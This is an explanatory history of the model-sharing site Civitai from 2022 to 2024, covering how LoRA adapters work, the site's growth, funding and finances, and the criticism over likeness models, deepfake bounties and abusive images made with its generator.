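# Civitai from 2022 to 2024: its founding and growth under Justin Maier

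## What Civitai hosts and how it started

Civitai is a website where people publish, download and rate modified versions of open image-generating models, mainly Stable Diffusion. Justin Maier, a software developer in Boise, Idaho, launched it in November 2022. Within a year it had about three million registered users and funding from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The site displays images prominently, but its main content is the model files used to generate them. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a study of Civitai's first two years, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) argue that model-sharing sites differ from other platforms because visitors can download a tool that makes new images without limit.

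### Stable Diffusion and its modifications

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training, roughly a billion of them in Stable Diffusion. When OpenAI introduced its text-to-image system, DALL·E, in early 2021, it released one component, CLIP, which matches images with text. Midjourney, which opened to the public in July 2022, kept its model on its own servers. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with weights that anyone could download. People with a suitable graphics card could run the model at home and modify it. Wagner and Cetinic call it the first open-source foundation model for images, a large general model that others build on. Volunteers soon wrote programs with buttons and menus for it, so users no longer had to type commands.

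Fine-tuning is the usual way to change such a model. It continues the training on a small set of new images, gradually adjusting the weights until the model can render a style, character or person that it handled badly before. DreamBooth, a method that researchers at Google and Boston University published in August 2022, needs only three to five photographs of a subject. The trainer pairs the photographs with a made-up word, and the model can then generate the subject whenever a prompt includes that word, even in poses and places not shown in the photographs. The researchers built DreamBooth for a Google model, but other developers soon adapted it to Stable Diffusion and released the code for free.

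DreamBooth alters weights throughout the model, so it produces a checkpoint, a complete model file that can generate images by itself. An adapter is a much smaller add-on file that changes what a checkpoint produces and cannot work without one. *SVDiff* (Han et al., 2023) sorts the methods of the time by what they train: the numbers that stand for a word of the prompt, the full weights, certain layers, or an added component. Training a new word or an added component produces a small file that is distributed separately from the model. Adapters made up 94 percent of everything published on Civitai up to January 2025, but they did not dominate the site at first.

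### How a LoRA works

The most important adapter in Civitai's history is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method that comes from research on language models. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) wanted to fine-tune GPT-3 with less storage and computing, since each fully fine-tuned version would add another 175 billion weights to store and run. They froze the original weights and trained a compact correction to them. This cut GPT-3's trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the graphics card memory needed by a factor of three. In their tests on four language models, quality matched or beat full fine-tuning.

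The saving comes from the shape of the correction. A neural network keeps its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and a layer multiplies its input *x* by such a matrix, *W*. Full fine-tuning replaces *W* with another matrix of the same size. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

Suppose that *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, which makes 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, *B* has 768 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 768 columns. Each holds 6,144 numbers, so the LoRA file stores only 12,288, about 2 percent as many as *W*. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so the software can add the two entry by entry. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count for a matrix of any size as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, compared with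 inputs times outputs for the full matrix.

Using so few numbers limits how the file can change the layer. *A* reduces the layer's 768 input numbers to 8, and *B* expands those 8 back to 768, so every change has to pass through those 8 numbers. A higher rank allows a more complex change but makes the file bigger. At rank 128, the same layer needs 196,608 numbers, a third as many as the original matrix.

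Freezing *W* has advantages besides size. *LoRA Support in Diffusers*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the largest general site for sharing AI models, says the frozen weights make the model less prone to "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities during new training. The user can also choose how strongly to apply the correction. Simo Ryu, an independent researcher, was the first to use LoRA with Stable Diffusion. *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, the guide to Ryu's code, describes multiplying the correction by a ratio from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which applies the full effect. A user can therefore use one checkpoint with any number of LoRAs, each at whatever strength suits the picture.

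Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, reported in its post *Introducing LoRA* that a DreamBooth model took about twenty minutes to train and produced a file of several gigabytes, while a LoRA took as little as eight minutes and produced a file of about 5 megabytes. In a tutorial from about early 2023, Wang gave similar sizes, roughly 3 megabytes for a LoRA and 5 gigabytes for a full model, but found that LoRAs on Civitai were often 100 or 200 megabytes because their makers used ranks such as 128 instead of the default of 4. A LoRA of rank 128 stores 32 times as many numbers as one of rank 4, which would increase a 3-megabyte file to about 96 megabytes.

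Even at 100 to 200 megabytes each, 25 to 50 LoRAs fit in the space of one 5-gigabyte checkpoint, and at 5 megabytes a thousand do. This lowers storage and traffic costs for a site that hosts hobbyists' files for free, and visitors can try a dozen styles in less time than one checkpoint takes to download. More people could also contribute, because training a LoRA requires less powerful hardware; Wang, for example, could finally fine-tune Stable Diffusion on an old consumer graphics card.

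### Maier's route to the idea

Maier came up with the idea for Civitai in the months before LoRA caught on among image makers. He described its origins in a December 2023 interview with Sharon Goldman, then a senior writer at VentureBeat, which AIPressRoom reposted as *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. In August 2022 a friend introduced him to Midjourney. He found its speed and choice of styles limiting, and moved to the community around Stable Diffusion. People there had begun to share models for particular styles, and some had found ways to make a model reproduce their own appearance. Maier then made one for each member of his family. Likeness models, which are made to reproduce a particular real person's appearance, later drew some of the heaviest criticism of the site. Other people were posting their models on Reddit and the chat service Discord, and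 Maier thought there should be a place where they were easier to browse.

Maier gave this account from memory more than a year later. Goldman writes in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* that a public relations firm offered her the interview after a run of hostile press, so that the company could give its side. Sources that don't rely on Maier's memory support the chronology. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of Civitai's code repository to 11 October 2022, six to ten weeks after his first look at Midjourney. Wagner and Cetinic's data on published content begin in late November. Gorwa and Veale (2023) write in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the site went online "quietly" in the late fall or early winter.

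The first version of the site addressed Maier's complaint about browsing. Hugging Face already hosted many of the same base models but showed visitors little of what a model could do. Civitai put large thumbnails of sample images next to each download and let logged-in users rate, like and comment. Gorwa and Veale quote a Reddit user who made the same comparison, saying that on Civitai "you can see instantly at a glance what models are what". This is useful for fine-tuned image models because users can't tell from a file's name or size what the pictures will look like.

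### The first catalogue

According to Maier, the site opened with 50 models, more or less "all that had been made" in the previous three months. Stable Diffusion had been out for about that long, but "all" is harder to believe because nobody had counted the models. They were scattered across forums and chat servers, which was the reason for building the site.

Which kinds of file the site took at the start is a more tangled matter. On its GitHub wiki Civitai describes itself as a place for sharing and rating Stable Diffusion models, textual inversions, aesthetic gradients and hypernetworks. "Models" here means checkpoints. The other three are older ways of customising an image model, and LoRAs have since largely displaced them:

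- A textual inversion leaves the model's weights alone and teaches it a new word, in the form of a string of numbers that the model reads as part of the prompt. For the first versions of Stable Diffusion one such word is 768 numbers, so the file can be as small as a few kilobytes.
- A hypernetwork is a small extra neural network that alters the prompt's signals as they enter the layers where text steers the image.
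- An aesthetic gradient reduces a set of favourite images to an average, expressed in the terms that CLIP uses to match images with text, and the software then nudges its reading of each prompt towards that average.

The description doesn't mention LoRAs, although Maier last edited the page in May 2024, when the site had been full of them for over a year. The introduction to the code repository still omitted them in October 2024. It lists the same add-on formats, plus VAEs (the component that turns the model's compressed internal image into pixels) and "any other crazy stuff people do to customize their AI generations". Evidently nobody updated the list, so the omission is not evidence of when LoRAs arrived.

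An email from Civitai's first weeks is better evidence of the formats it hosted than its own description. In the holiday season of 2022, Civitai's staff wrote to an artist who works as SamDoesArts to announce a contest among models that imitated the artist's style. Gorwa and Veale reproduce the email, which lists eight entries. One is a hypernetwork, one is a textual inversion, and the other six appear to be checkpoints. Names such as "Ultramerge" and "blend" suggest that some makers had combined existing models. The list confirms three of the four formats in the description. The only evidence for the fourth, aesthetic gradients, is the description itself. The list also suggests how quickly the site was growing, since it had opened with 50 models and now had eight for a single artist.

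None of the eight is a LoRA, which suggests that LoRAs were not yet common on the site, although the list is too short to prove that there were none. By 13 February 2023, when Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023) appeared, Hugging Face had adopted Ryu's idea and published its own training scripts. Only a few weeks after LoRA was added to Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image models, Wang could already generalise about the size of the LoRAs on Civitai. They must therefore have become established there between about December 2022 and early 2023. Civitai's developer documentation lists LoRA after the four original file formats, which fits this timing, although a programmer may have had other reasons for the sequence.

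Maier built Civitai in October and November 2022 for a community that mostly shared checkpoints and textual inversions. In the December 2023 interview, he described the vast majority of the site's users as LoRA enthusiasts, which may well have been true by then.

### Who founded it

Goldman calls Maier the founder, and the story he told her mentions no partner, only the friend with Midjourney. Before that, outsiders had little information about who was behind the site. Gorwa and Veale write of "founders" who kept a low profile and refused to speak with the media, and they found no "about" or "contact" page on the site. Civitai's own documentation calls the project "a labor of love from a small team" but doesn't name the team's members.

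A second founder, Maxfield Hulker, appears in sources from 2024. The page for *When AI Meets Art* (Moore, Norouzi and colleagues, 2024), an Andreessen Horowitz podcast episode, lists Maier as "Cofounder & CEO" and Hulker as "Cofounder & COO". According to the notes to The TED AI Show's *Building an AI creator community w/ Civitai founders* (2024), from November of that year, the two men created Civitai because Midjourney's closed model "wasn't enough" and they "wanted to go deeper". Hulker's claim to the title is sound, since he took part in both programmes alongside Maier, and Andreessen Horowitz, as an investor in the company, had reason to know who its founders were.

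The evidence for a third founder is much weaker. An unofficial startup directory lists Briant Diehl after Maier and Hulker in its entry *Civitai*, but gives no date, role or source, and no other account of the founding mentions Diehl. According to the VentureBeat interview, the company had four people until June 2023, which is consistent with a third founder but doesn't show that Diehl was one.

Maier and Hulker can both be founders even if they started at different times, since a company can give someone the title "cofounder" at any point. The idea for Civitai was Maier's, according to the only detailed accounts of it, and his GitHub profile prominently features Civitai's repository and an extension that brings the site's models into a popular Stable Diffusion program. The notes for the two podcasts don't include when Hulker joined or what he did before the site opened.

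## The founders' case and how the site became a company

Maier attributed Civitai's growth to serving hobbyists whom other products had neglected. In the VentureBeat interview, which AIPressRoom reposted, he described Midjourney as a tool for consumers and Hugging Face as a tool for businesses. Civitai, he said, was for people who wanted to "dive a little deeper" without having to learn how machine learning works. Midjourney turned a typed prompt into an attractive picture, but its users couldn't train the model on a character of their own or add a style someone else had made. On Hugging Face, people could download a model and do both if they knew which files to pick and how to run them.

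Maier overstated the difference between Civitai and Hugging Face, where hobbyists could also download models for free. Civitai's advantage was mostly in how it presented models.

### What hobbyists got from the site

Sample images were only the most visible difference. A Reddit user whom Gorwa and Veale quote preferred Civitai to Hugging Face and Replicate for its "model filtering and easy access to version information and creators". Filters matter because an adapter made for one version of Stable Diffusion often fails with another. A version history lets users go back to an older file if the new release gives worse pictures. On a creator's page, users who like one model can find others by the same person, and reviews help them judge whether a file works as well as its maker's hand-picked samples suggest.

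Civitai also encouraged members to record the prompt and models used to make each image they posted, according to Voicebot's *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M*. A visitor who liked a picture could download the same files, copy the prompt and get something similar. This was an easier way for beginners to learn than reading technical documentation, and it fits Maier's description of the audience.

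A couple of Reddit comments aren't enough evidence of why millions of people came to the site, but these comments are not promotional. They come from a thread titled "Civitai alternatives", where another user complained about sexual content and wanted to stop using Civitai.

Maier also argued that hobbyists improved the technology by building on each other's work. One person trains a model that draws better faces or hands, another merges it with a second model, and the result becomes the starting point for further training. He thought this community had advanced image generation "perhaps even further than Stability", meaning Stability AI, the much richer company behind Stable Diffusion. He gave no measurements to support the comparison. Merging seems to have begun early, judging by the SamDoesArts contest, and it is easier when the models are all in one place.

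### Users, visitors and visits

Maier told VentureBeat that the site had 100,000 users in January 2023 and a million by March. In November Civitai had three million registered members and about 7,000 more were joining each day, according to Voicebot. Civitai's *2024 Transparency Report* lists 3.2 million new users for all of 2024.

| Period | New users | Approximate pace per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | 900,000 | 15,000 |
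| March to November 2023 | 2 million | 8,000 |
| November 2023 | not given | 7,000 |
| 2024 | 3.2 million | 8,700 |

The first pace assumes that the milestones were two months apart. Maier named only the months, so the gap could have been from one to three months, and the pace from 10,000 to 30,000 users a day. Even 10,000 a day is faster than the later rates. Before January the site had gained only about 2,000 users a day. Sign-ups therefore rose sharply in early 2023, fell by roughly half and then stayed fairly steady for almost two years.

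The growth came just as LoRAs were becoming common on the site, and LoRAs would have suited the hobbyists Maier had in mind. But many people were discovering image generators in those months, so the timing alone can't show how much of the growth was due to LoRAs.

A rule change may have raised the later sign-up figures. Gorwa and Veale report that around mid-2023 Civitai began to require an account to view images or models that might be sexual. Some people who signed up after that would previously have browsed without registering, so interest in the site may have cooled more after March than the sign-ups suggest.

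If 7,000 people a day kept joining until the end of 2023, Civitai had about 3.3 million accounts by then and about 6.5 million a year later. Many of those accounts were probably dormant, so the totals don't show how many people used the site in a given month.

Civitai reported 10 million unique visitors a month in November 2023. Only three million accounts existed, so at least seven in ten visitors had none, assuming that the company counted each person once. (Such counts often record someone with a phone and a laptop as two visitors.) The number of visits was higher because it includes every return. Gorwa and Veale cite an outside estimate of 25 to 30 million visits a month in August 2023, apparently more than Hugging Face received. That is about three visits per visitor, if the audience was the same size in August as in November.

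The company later claimed "5M monthly active members" in *Civitai*, its entry on the product directory Product Hunt. The entry is undated but mentions Project Odyssey, an AI film competition that Civitai launched in 2024. Five million would be more than three-quarters of all the accounts at the end of that year, an implausibly high share for a free website. "Members" may include visitors without accounts, or the entry may date from after 2024.

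Growth in 2024 came more from activity than from faster sign-ups. Civitai's *Two Years of Community-Driven Innovation* (2024), its second-birthday post, reports that active creators had quadrupled in a year and reactions to posts had increased elevenfold, but gives no starting numbers for either. The post also credits the site's growth entirely to word of mouth, with "zero paid marketing" up to 11 November 2024. Civitai's 2024 accounts group marketing with taxes and digital tools in one category of costs, but don't show what the marketing spending was for. The claim is easy to believe for the early growth, because the site reached a million users with four staff and, as far as is known, no outside investment.

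### The team and the seed round

The company had four people in June 2023. By December it had 15, and Maier told VentureBeat that half the team worked on content moderation, which would be seven or eight people. A year later Civitai had 22 staff in five countries, all working remotely. More than 60 percent worked on the platform, which left at most eight people for moderation, community involvement and content creation. The number of moderators therefore probably didn't grow in 2024, unless Maier's "half" had included developers who built moderation tools.

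Civitai paid for this expansion partly with a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment from outsiders. Andreessen Horowitz led the $5.1 million round. The deal became public on 14 November 2023 because of a question from 404 Media, an independent technology news site that had been investigating Civitai since the summer. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* recounts that the firm's job board for companies it had funded listed five vacancies at Civitai. The firm regularly announces its investments but had not announced this one, and it did not respond to 404 Media. A Civitai employee replied on Discord that an announcement would come shortly, and the company published a press release minutes later. Civitai must already have been preparing to announce the deal, because a press release takes longer than that to write and approve,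 so the question probably affected only the timing.

The vacancies had been online for more than 30 days, which puts the investment in mid-October at the latest. VCBacked, a directory of startups, dates the round to June 2023 in its entry *Civitai*. The directory is not very reliable. It wrongly gives June as the month of the announcement and places the company in San Francisco instead of Boise. But the team also began to grow beyond four people in June, and a small company usually hires after it has raised money. The round probably closed around then, about five months before the public learned of it.

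Gorwa and Veale also comment on the choice of investor, noting that Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had recently published a manifesto that attacked "trust and safety" and "risk management" as obstacles to innovation. Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for work such as content moderation, which Maier said occupied half of his staff.

Civitai planned to spend the money mostly on features. Voicebot reported that Maier wanted to complete a "v1" of the site by the end of 2023, with redesigned profiles, messaging and an image generator. He then wanted to expand from images to text, video and audio, and eventually to let creators license their models.

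### From a free library to a paid service

The main running costs of a library of downloadable files are storage and traffic. In 2024, Civitai's users downloaded 291.4 million files, totaling 194 petabytes, or about 670 megabytes per file, and hosting cost the company $488,000. At first, the site did not generate images itself. Visitors ran the models on their own graphics cards or followed a link to an outside service that ran Stable Diffusion in the cloud. This excluded many people without a suitable card and left Civitai with little to charge for.

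The company told VentureBeat that it tested its own image generator internally in June 2023 and opened it to users in September. Anyone with a browser could then pick a checkpoint and a few LoRAs, type a prompt and receive a picture. By December users were making 3 million images a day, according to Goldman. Voicebot's November report listed an on-site generator among the features to come, so the September version may have been preliminary.

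By November 2023, the site also let users train a custom model by uploading example images, which took about an hour. Users trained 445,600 LoRAs this way in 2024, more than the 320,300 models of all kinds published on the site that year. At least 125,000 of the LoRAs therefore stayed private or went elsewhere.

Both services run on GPUs, the graphics processors that AI models need, so every image costs money to make. Civitai charged through Buzz, its on-site currency, which members could buy or earn by taking part, for example by reporting content that broke the rules. Buzz began as a way to tip creators. Later, people could also spend it on LoRA training, profile decorations and bounties, which are public requests for a model or image with a reward in Buzz. Image generation, the most popular service, remained free until April 2024.

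In early 2024 Civitai asked its users how it should pay for itself. According to Civitai's *Path to Sustainability*, they mainly wanted the site to stay open and free. The company chose advertising, which members could avoid by paying for a membership, and promised creators a share of the income. Maier admitted in the same post that he had used an ad blocker for over a decade. Some pages showed five or six ads at once, and those next to sexual content were of such poor quality that Civitai soon removed them. After about three weeks it turned off the rest, because Maier didn't want the cookie banner they required. Ads seem to have returned later in the year in a more limited form.

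Charging for generation mattered far more. Civitai began doing so in April and later gave 25 percent of the revenue, in Buzz, to the creators whose models people used. Established creators could also charge a small Buzz fee for early access to new models. Users generated 599.6 million images and videos on the site in 2024, or about 1.6 million a day. That was roughly half the rate the company had reported in December 2023. The new price probably explains part of the drop, although the earlier figure may also have come from an unusually busy period.

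### Rented computing

Civitai rented computing power instead of buying its own. A company called OctoML first ran the generator on Amazon's servers, as 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes, but it ended the relationship in December 2023 over what users were generating. Civitai then spread the work more widely. "We use multiple GPU and inference providers," a spokesperson told 404 Media for a 2024 article that a forum user reposted as *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop*. (Inference is the running of a trained model, as opposed to the training.)

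One provider was Salad, which borrows idle graphics cards in people's gaming computers and pays the owners in gift cards and game items, according to PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time*. In *Connect your GPU to our Generation Network and earn Buzz!*, Civitai invited its own members to join. A member could lend a graphics card to Salad, get paid in Buzz and spend it on training a LoRA.

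The suppliers' figures need caution because they come from undated marketing pages. Salad's *The orchestration cloud* quotes Maier as saying that more than 600 Salad GPUs delivered 10 million images a day. Each GPU would have to finish an image about every five seconds, day and night. A good consumer card can work that fast, but 10 million a day is six times Civitai's daily average for 2024, so the figure makes more sense as a peak or as the network's capacity.

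Runpod, which rents out GPUs for training, quotes a Civitai engineer who counted 868,069 LoRAs in one month, almost twice as many as Civitai reported for all of 2024. The page mentions Project Odyssey, so it dates from 2024 or later, and the month may fall in 2025. Alternatively, the engineer may have counted every intermediate version that a training run saves. Runpod's other figure, 50 million images generated on Civitai each month, almost exactly matches the 2024 average.

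### Costs and income in 2024

Civitai's *2024 Transparency Report* gives the amounts below. The totals follow from its amounts and percentages.

| Costs | Amount | Income | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $2.6 million | Image and video generation | $1.7 million |
| GPUs | $1.2 million | LoRA training | $300,600 |
| Hosting | $488,000 | Profile decorations | $78,500 |
| Safety measures, legal fees and public relations | $379,500 | Advertising | $24,600 |
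| Payment processing, licences and similar fees | $267,500 | Featured content | $3,900 |
| Taxes, marketing and digital tools | $234,900 | | |
| Payments and support for creators | $115,000 | | |
| **Total** | **$5.2 million** | **Total** | **$2.1 million** |

Civitai lost about $3.2 million in 2024, equal to three-fifths of the seed round. GPUs, hosting and service fees together cost about $1.9 million, slightly less than the company's income, so computing was not the main reason for the loss. The paid services roughly covered the technical cost of running the site, including the free library, but left almost nothing for salaries.

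The income is less certain than the costs because Civitai calculated it from the "Yellow Buzz" that users spent. Yellow Buzz is the kind that people buy, but the company had also been giving it away as a reward, so some of the spending may not represent money received. Buzz that people had bought but not yet spent would make the income figure too low.

Civitai's losses also limited what it could pay the people who supplied its models. Under its first Creators Program, they could exchange 1,000 Buzz for a dollar, less a 30 percent fee. Maier wrote in Civitai's *Evolving Our Creators Program* that the company admitted only about 50 creators because it couldn't afford more. If the whole $115,000 had gone to them, each would have received about $2,300 for the year. In early 2025 Maier announced that Civitai would replace the fixed rate with a monthly pool, set as a share of the previous month's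 revenue. The change was meant to let thousands more creators take part without committing Civitai to payments it couldn't afford.

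## The critics' case and Maier's replies

The strongest version of the critics' case is that Civitai attracted users and earned money partly by making it easy to find, combine and commission models for sexual images of real people who had not consented. 404 Media made most of this case in a series of reports in 2023. Its reporters acknowledged that Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, but objected that the site still distributed the models people used to make them.

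### 404 Media's reports in 2023

404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* examined Civitai's catalogue of models. Visitors could browse thousands of models for particular sexual acts and poses, some with tens of thousands of downloads. Their makers had trained them on photographs of real people, taken from Reddit and elsewhere without permission. Sex workers whose pictures had been used this way told the reporters they were terrified of the consequences. Civitai also hosted models that reproduced real people's likenesses, which users could combine with the sexual models. 404 Media had seen the resulting images on Civitai, its Discord server and other sites.

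Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporters that the problem had existed since deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, appeared six years earlier. But the tools had become easier to use, he said, so they now threatened people with "even a modest digital footprint". The download counts show strong demand for models that generate sexual images, but not how many people combined those models with someone's likeness, because they usually did that on their own computers.

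In November 404 Media reported on bounties, a new feature that let members pay for models of specific people. When the seed round became public that month, 404 Media wrote that Civitai "profits from" nonconsensual pornography and cited the bounties as part of the evidence. In December it published leaked messages from OctoML, the company that ran Civitai's image generator.

Maier thought these reports misrepresented the site's users, and he disputed 404 Media's figure for the share of NSFW images. He told Goldman that the "bad actors" were "such a small portion" of the site's use but made Civitai "an easy target".

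### How bounties worked

A member who wanted a model or picture wrote a description, added example images, set a deadline and offered a reward in Buzz. Other members submitted entries, and the requester chose one or more winners. Since 1,000 Buzz cost a dollar, members were paying strangers real money for custom work. Civitai permitted most subjects, including real people. A Civitai representative, explaining the feature to VentureBeat in the interview that AIPressRoom reposted, gave the example of a model for photorealistic images of Tom Cruise.

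Critics objected that bounties let someone with no technical skill name a person and have others compete to train a model of that person's likeness. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* found that many of the early requests were for celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant presence online. An Instagram influencer who was the subject of a bounty called it "beyond hurtful" and didn't know what she could do about it.

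Maier replied that the idea dated from December 2022. He said people were already contacting model makers on Discord or Patreon, a site for paying creators, and offering tips for things they wanted. Civitai gave the practice a name and its own page, which he saw as a way for newcomers to learn what people wanted. Maier is the only source for the date, but his account is plausible, and it means that Civitai did not create the demand. It doesn't address the complaint that Civitai made the trade easier. The company moved scattered private arrangements onto a public board with a built-in currency, on a site with 10 million visitors a month.

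The company's representative also told VentureBeat in its defence that bounties came under the site's rules, which prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". Software scanned uploads, and if it detected both a likeness model and signs of mature content, a moderator had to review the image before it appeared. Only the requester could see entries to a bounty. To publish the winning model, the requester had to add at least three sample images, which went through the same checks. But the checks applied only to images, and most requesters were buying a model, so a likeness model with three innocent samples would pass whatever its owner planned to do with it.

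People could also ask Civitai to remove their likeness, though Maier said they rarely did. The company took down the influencer's bounty after reading about her and was working on a way for people to "claim their likeness". The small number of requests is weak evidence that few people minded, because a person had to discover that a model existed before they could complain, and private entries made that harder.

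### What people requested

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) provides the best test of these claims. It covers the 4,847 publicly listed Civitai bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 62 percent were for LoRAs and 30 percent for images. Requesters had awarded a prize in 84 percent of cases, so most requests produced something they were willing to pay for.

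The researchers classed a bounty as NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or higher, and 43 percent of bounties met that definition. Including those that mentioned such content only in words raised the share to 48 percent. The share rose over time and passed half of each week's new bounties by September 2024. An R rating can also mean graphic violence, so not all of these requests were sexual. When the researchers ran the example images through OpenAI's moderation software, it flagged sexual content in 23 percent of the bounties that had images.

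The researchers used a language model to find bounties that requested real people, and a human annotator then checked each one it flagged. This left 323, or about one in fifteen of the bounties. Women were the subject of 289 and men of 31, and actors were by far the largest group. 404 Media was therefore right about who the targets were. Its description of the early bounties suggests a higher proportion of requests for real people, but that proportion may have changed after the launch, and Civitai banned such bounties in August 2024. The sample also leaves out anything Civitai had deleted before the researchers collected their data.

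Only 24 of the 323 were NSFW, which seems to favour Maier, but the true number is probably higher. The language model could not process very explicit pictures, so for bounties that Civitai had already rated NSFW it was given only the title and description, and it would have missed a person who appeared only in the images. A likeness model made for a worksafe request can also produce sexual pictures, and Ghosh and colleagues had no data on what requesters did with the files.

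The payments were small, averaging $5.30 for a worksafe bounty and $6.00 for an NSFW one, and they totaled about $27,300. At those averages, the 323 requests for real people were worth roughly $1,700. Some requesters also paid people unofficially, so the real totals were higher, but they would have to be many times higher to matter to a company with an income of $2.1 million in 2024. The rewards also went to other members, not to Civitai. The study is much stronger evidence that likeness models were easy to commission, often for a few dollars, than that bounties made Civitai rich. If the company earned substantial money from such material, it did so through image generation, its main source of income.

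Civitai's enforcement was uneven. It placed a notice on some bounties for real people saying that only worksafe images and non-commercial use were allowed. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the worksafe requests but on only 14 of the 24 NSFW ones (58 percent), where it mattered most. Requests for real people continued after the August 2024 ban, and some were still online when the researchers wrote their paper. In four cases the requester claimed to be the subject or the subject's spouse, in one case only after other users had questioned the request. Civitai had no procedure for checking such claims.

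### The break with OctoML

The most serious allegations concerned Civitai's own image generator. On 5 December 2023, 404 Media published internal messages in which OctoML's staff discussed what users were making. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, OctoML knew that this included sexual images of real people without their consent and pornographic depictions of children. One model that alarmed the staff was the third most downloaded on Civitai, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023). It was supposed to be a "pretty SFW model", but according to one message, some of its output "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media also saw several users' prompts requesting both kinds of material.

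Civitai already prohibited all sexual depictions of minors and said it banned anyone who uploaded one. Maier told VentureBeat that the site's policies predated 404 Media's reports. The generator's technical safeguards were newer. On the day of the report, Civitai introduced a filter for prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also began adding an embedding, or textual inversion, to every prompt with a mature theme to steer the model away from depicting children. When 404 Media tested the celebrity filter two days later, it worked for some names but not others.

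By the evening of 5 December, Civitai had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. The company was then reporting about 3 million generated images a day, so if the embedding had been running for only about a day, nearly half of all prompts had triggered it. The list of trigger words may have been broad, and mature themes are not always sexual. Still, the count suggests that adult themes were common in the images people generated, whatever their share of posted images.

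OctoML first indicated that it would keep Civitai as a customer. Later that week it added its own filter, which blocked all sexually explicit images, and on Saturday, 9 December, it announced that it was ending the relationship. Civitai encouraged users to complain to OctoML about images it had blocked unfairly and said it was looking for a provider "who believes in the open source way". By Saturday morning Civitai had found a candidate and told users that NSFW generation might return the next day. Its hurry shows that it treated adult images as a service worth restoring quickly, but not that it wanted the abusive images back, because OctoML's filter had blocked legal adult images too. One user commented that NSFW content had "made Civitai unique".

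### Why Maier allowed adult content

Maier told Goldman that he had grown up Mormon and was "not a huge fan of pornography". He knew before the launch that people used Stable Diffusion to make it, so he gave visitors control over what they saw. Midjourney and OpenAI banned such images, but Maier allowed them because he feared "hampering the development of the community too early".

His explanation drew on the parable of the weeds in the Gospel of Matthew. Servants want to pull up the weeds in a field, but their master tells them to wait until the harvest, because they would uproot the wheat too. Maier thought the people making pornography also helped everyone else, because others merged their improvements in anatomy into models for portraits or anime. He argued that anatomical concepts overlap inside a model, so leaving out genitals could make the fingers "look funny".

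The general idea is sound, because a model uses the same weights for many subjects, so training on one can change how it draws another. But the change can improve or worsen the results, and merging models can also pass a sexual model's tendencies to one that people use for ordinary pictures.

Maier's main evidence was Stable Diffusion 2. He said that after complaints about nudity in the first version's training data, Stability AI trained a new model without it that "could not render good looking people". Stability AI used an automatic classifier to remove sexual images from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022, and many users found that the new model drew people worse. But when the company released version 2.1 two weeks later, it explained that the filter had been too strict and had greatly reduced the number of people in the data. For 2.1, it trained the model further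 with a looser filter.

This only partly supports Maier's argument. Crude filtering did damage a model's ability to draw people, but losing ordinary pictures of people is enough to explain much of that damage. Version 2.0 also had a different component for processing prompts, so it is hard to attribute any one fault to the missing nudity. The first version, trained without that filter, was already notorious for drawing hands badly.

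Even if the argument were entirely right, it would justify allowing models of human anatomy but not models of particular people, because a model can learn to draw a hand without being trained on pictures of a named actress. Civitai could have banned likeness models in 2023 and kept all the anatomical work that Maier valued. He had reasons beyond the parable to like models of real people, having made some of his own family before he built the site.

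### What happens after a download

404 Media's central objection was that Civitai's rules stopped working once a file left the site. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes seeing this in online communities devoted to nonconsensual pornography. People downloaded likeness models and sexual models from Civitai, combined them on their own computers or rented servers, and posted the results to porn sites, social media and the messaging service Telegram. They linked to Civitai when they explained to others how easy this was. Most of the likeness models were of film stars and minor internet celebrities, but some were of private people.

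In 2023, a Civitai representative conceded to VentureBeat that someone could download a likeness model and use it in a program with fewer filters, but said that nobody could create or post such images on Civitai itself. 404 Media's test of the celebrity filter that week showed that the second claim was overstated. Moderating images on the site also could not control what people did elsewhere, so Civitai's real choice was whether to distribute the likeness models at all.

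### The rules since 2024

Payment companies eventually forced that choice. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Its card processor found these changes insufficient and cut the site off in May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, then banned all models and images of real people, including worksafe ones. The company cited new laws and said that prospective payment partners required the change. Maiberg found people in a Telegram channel for nonconsensual pornography complaining about the loss, which suggests that Civitai had been an important source for them. But by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's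 *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

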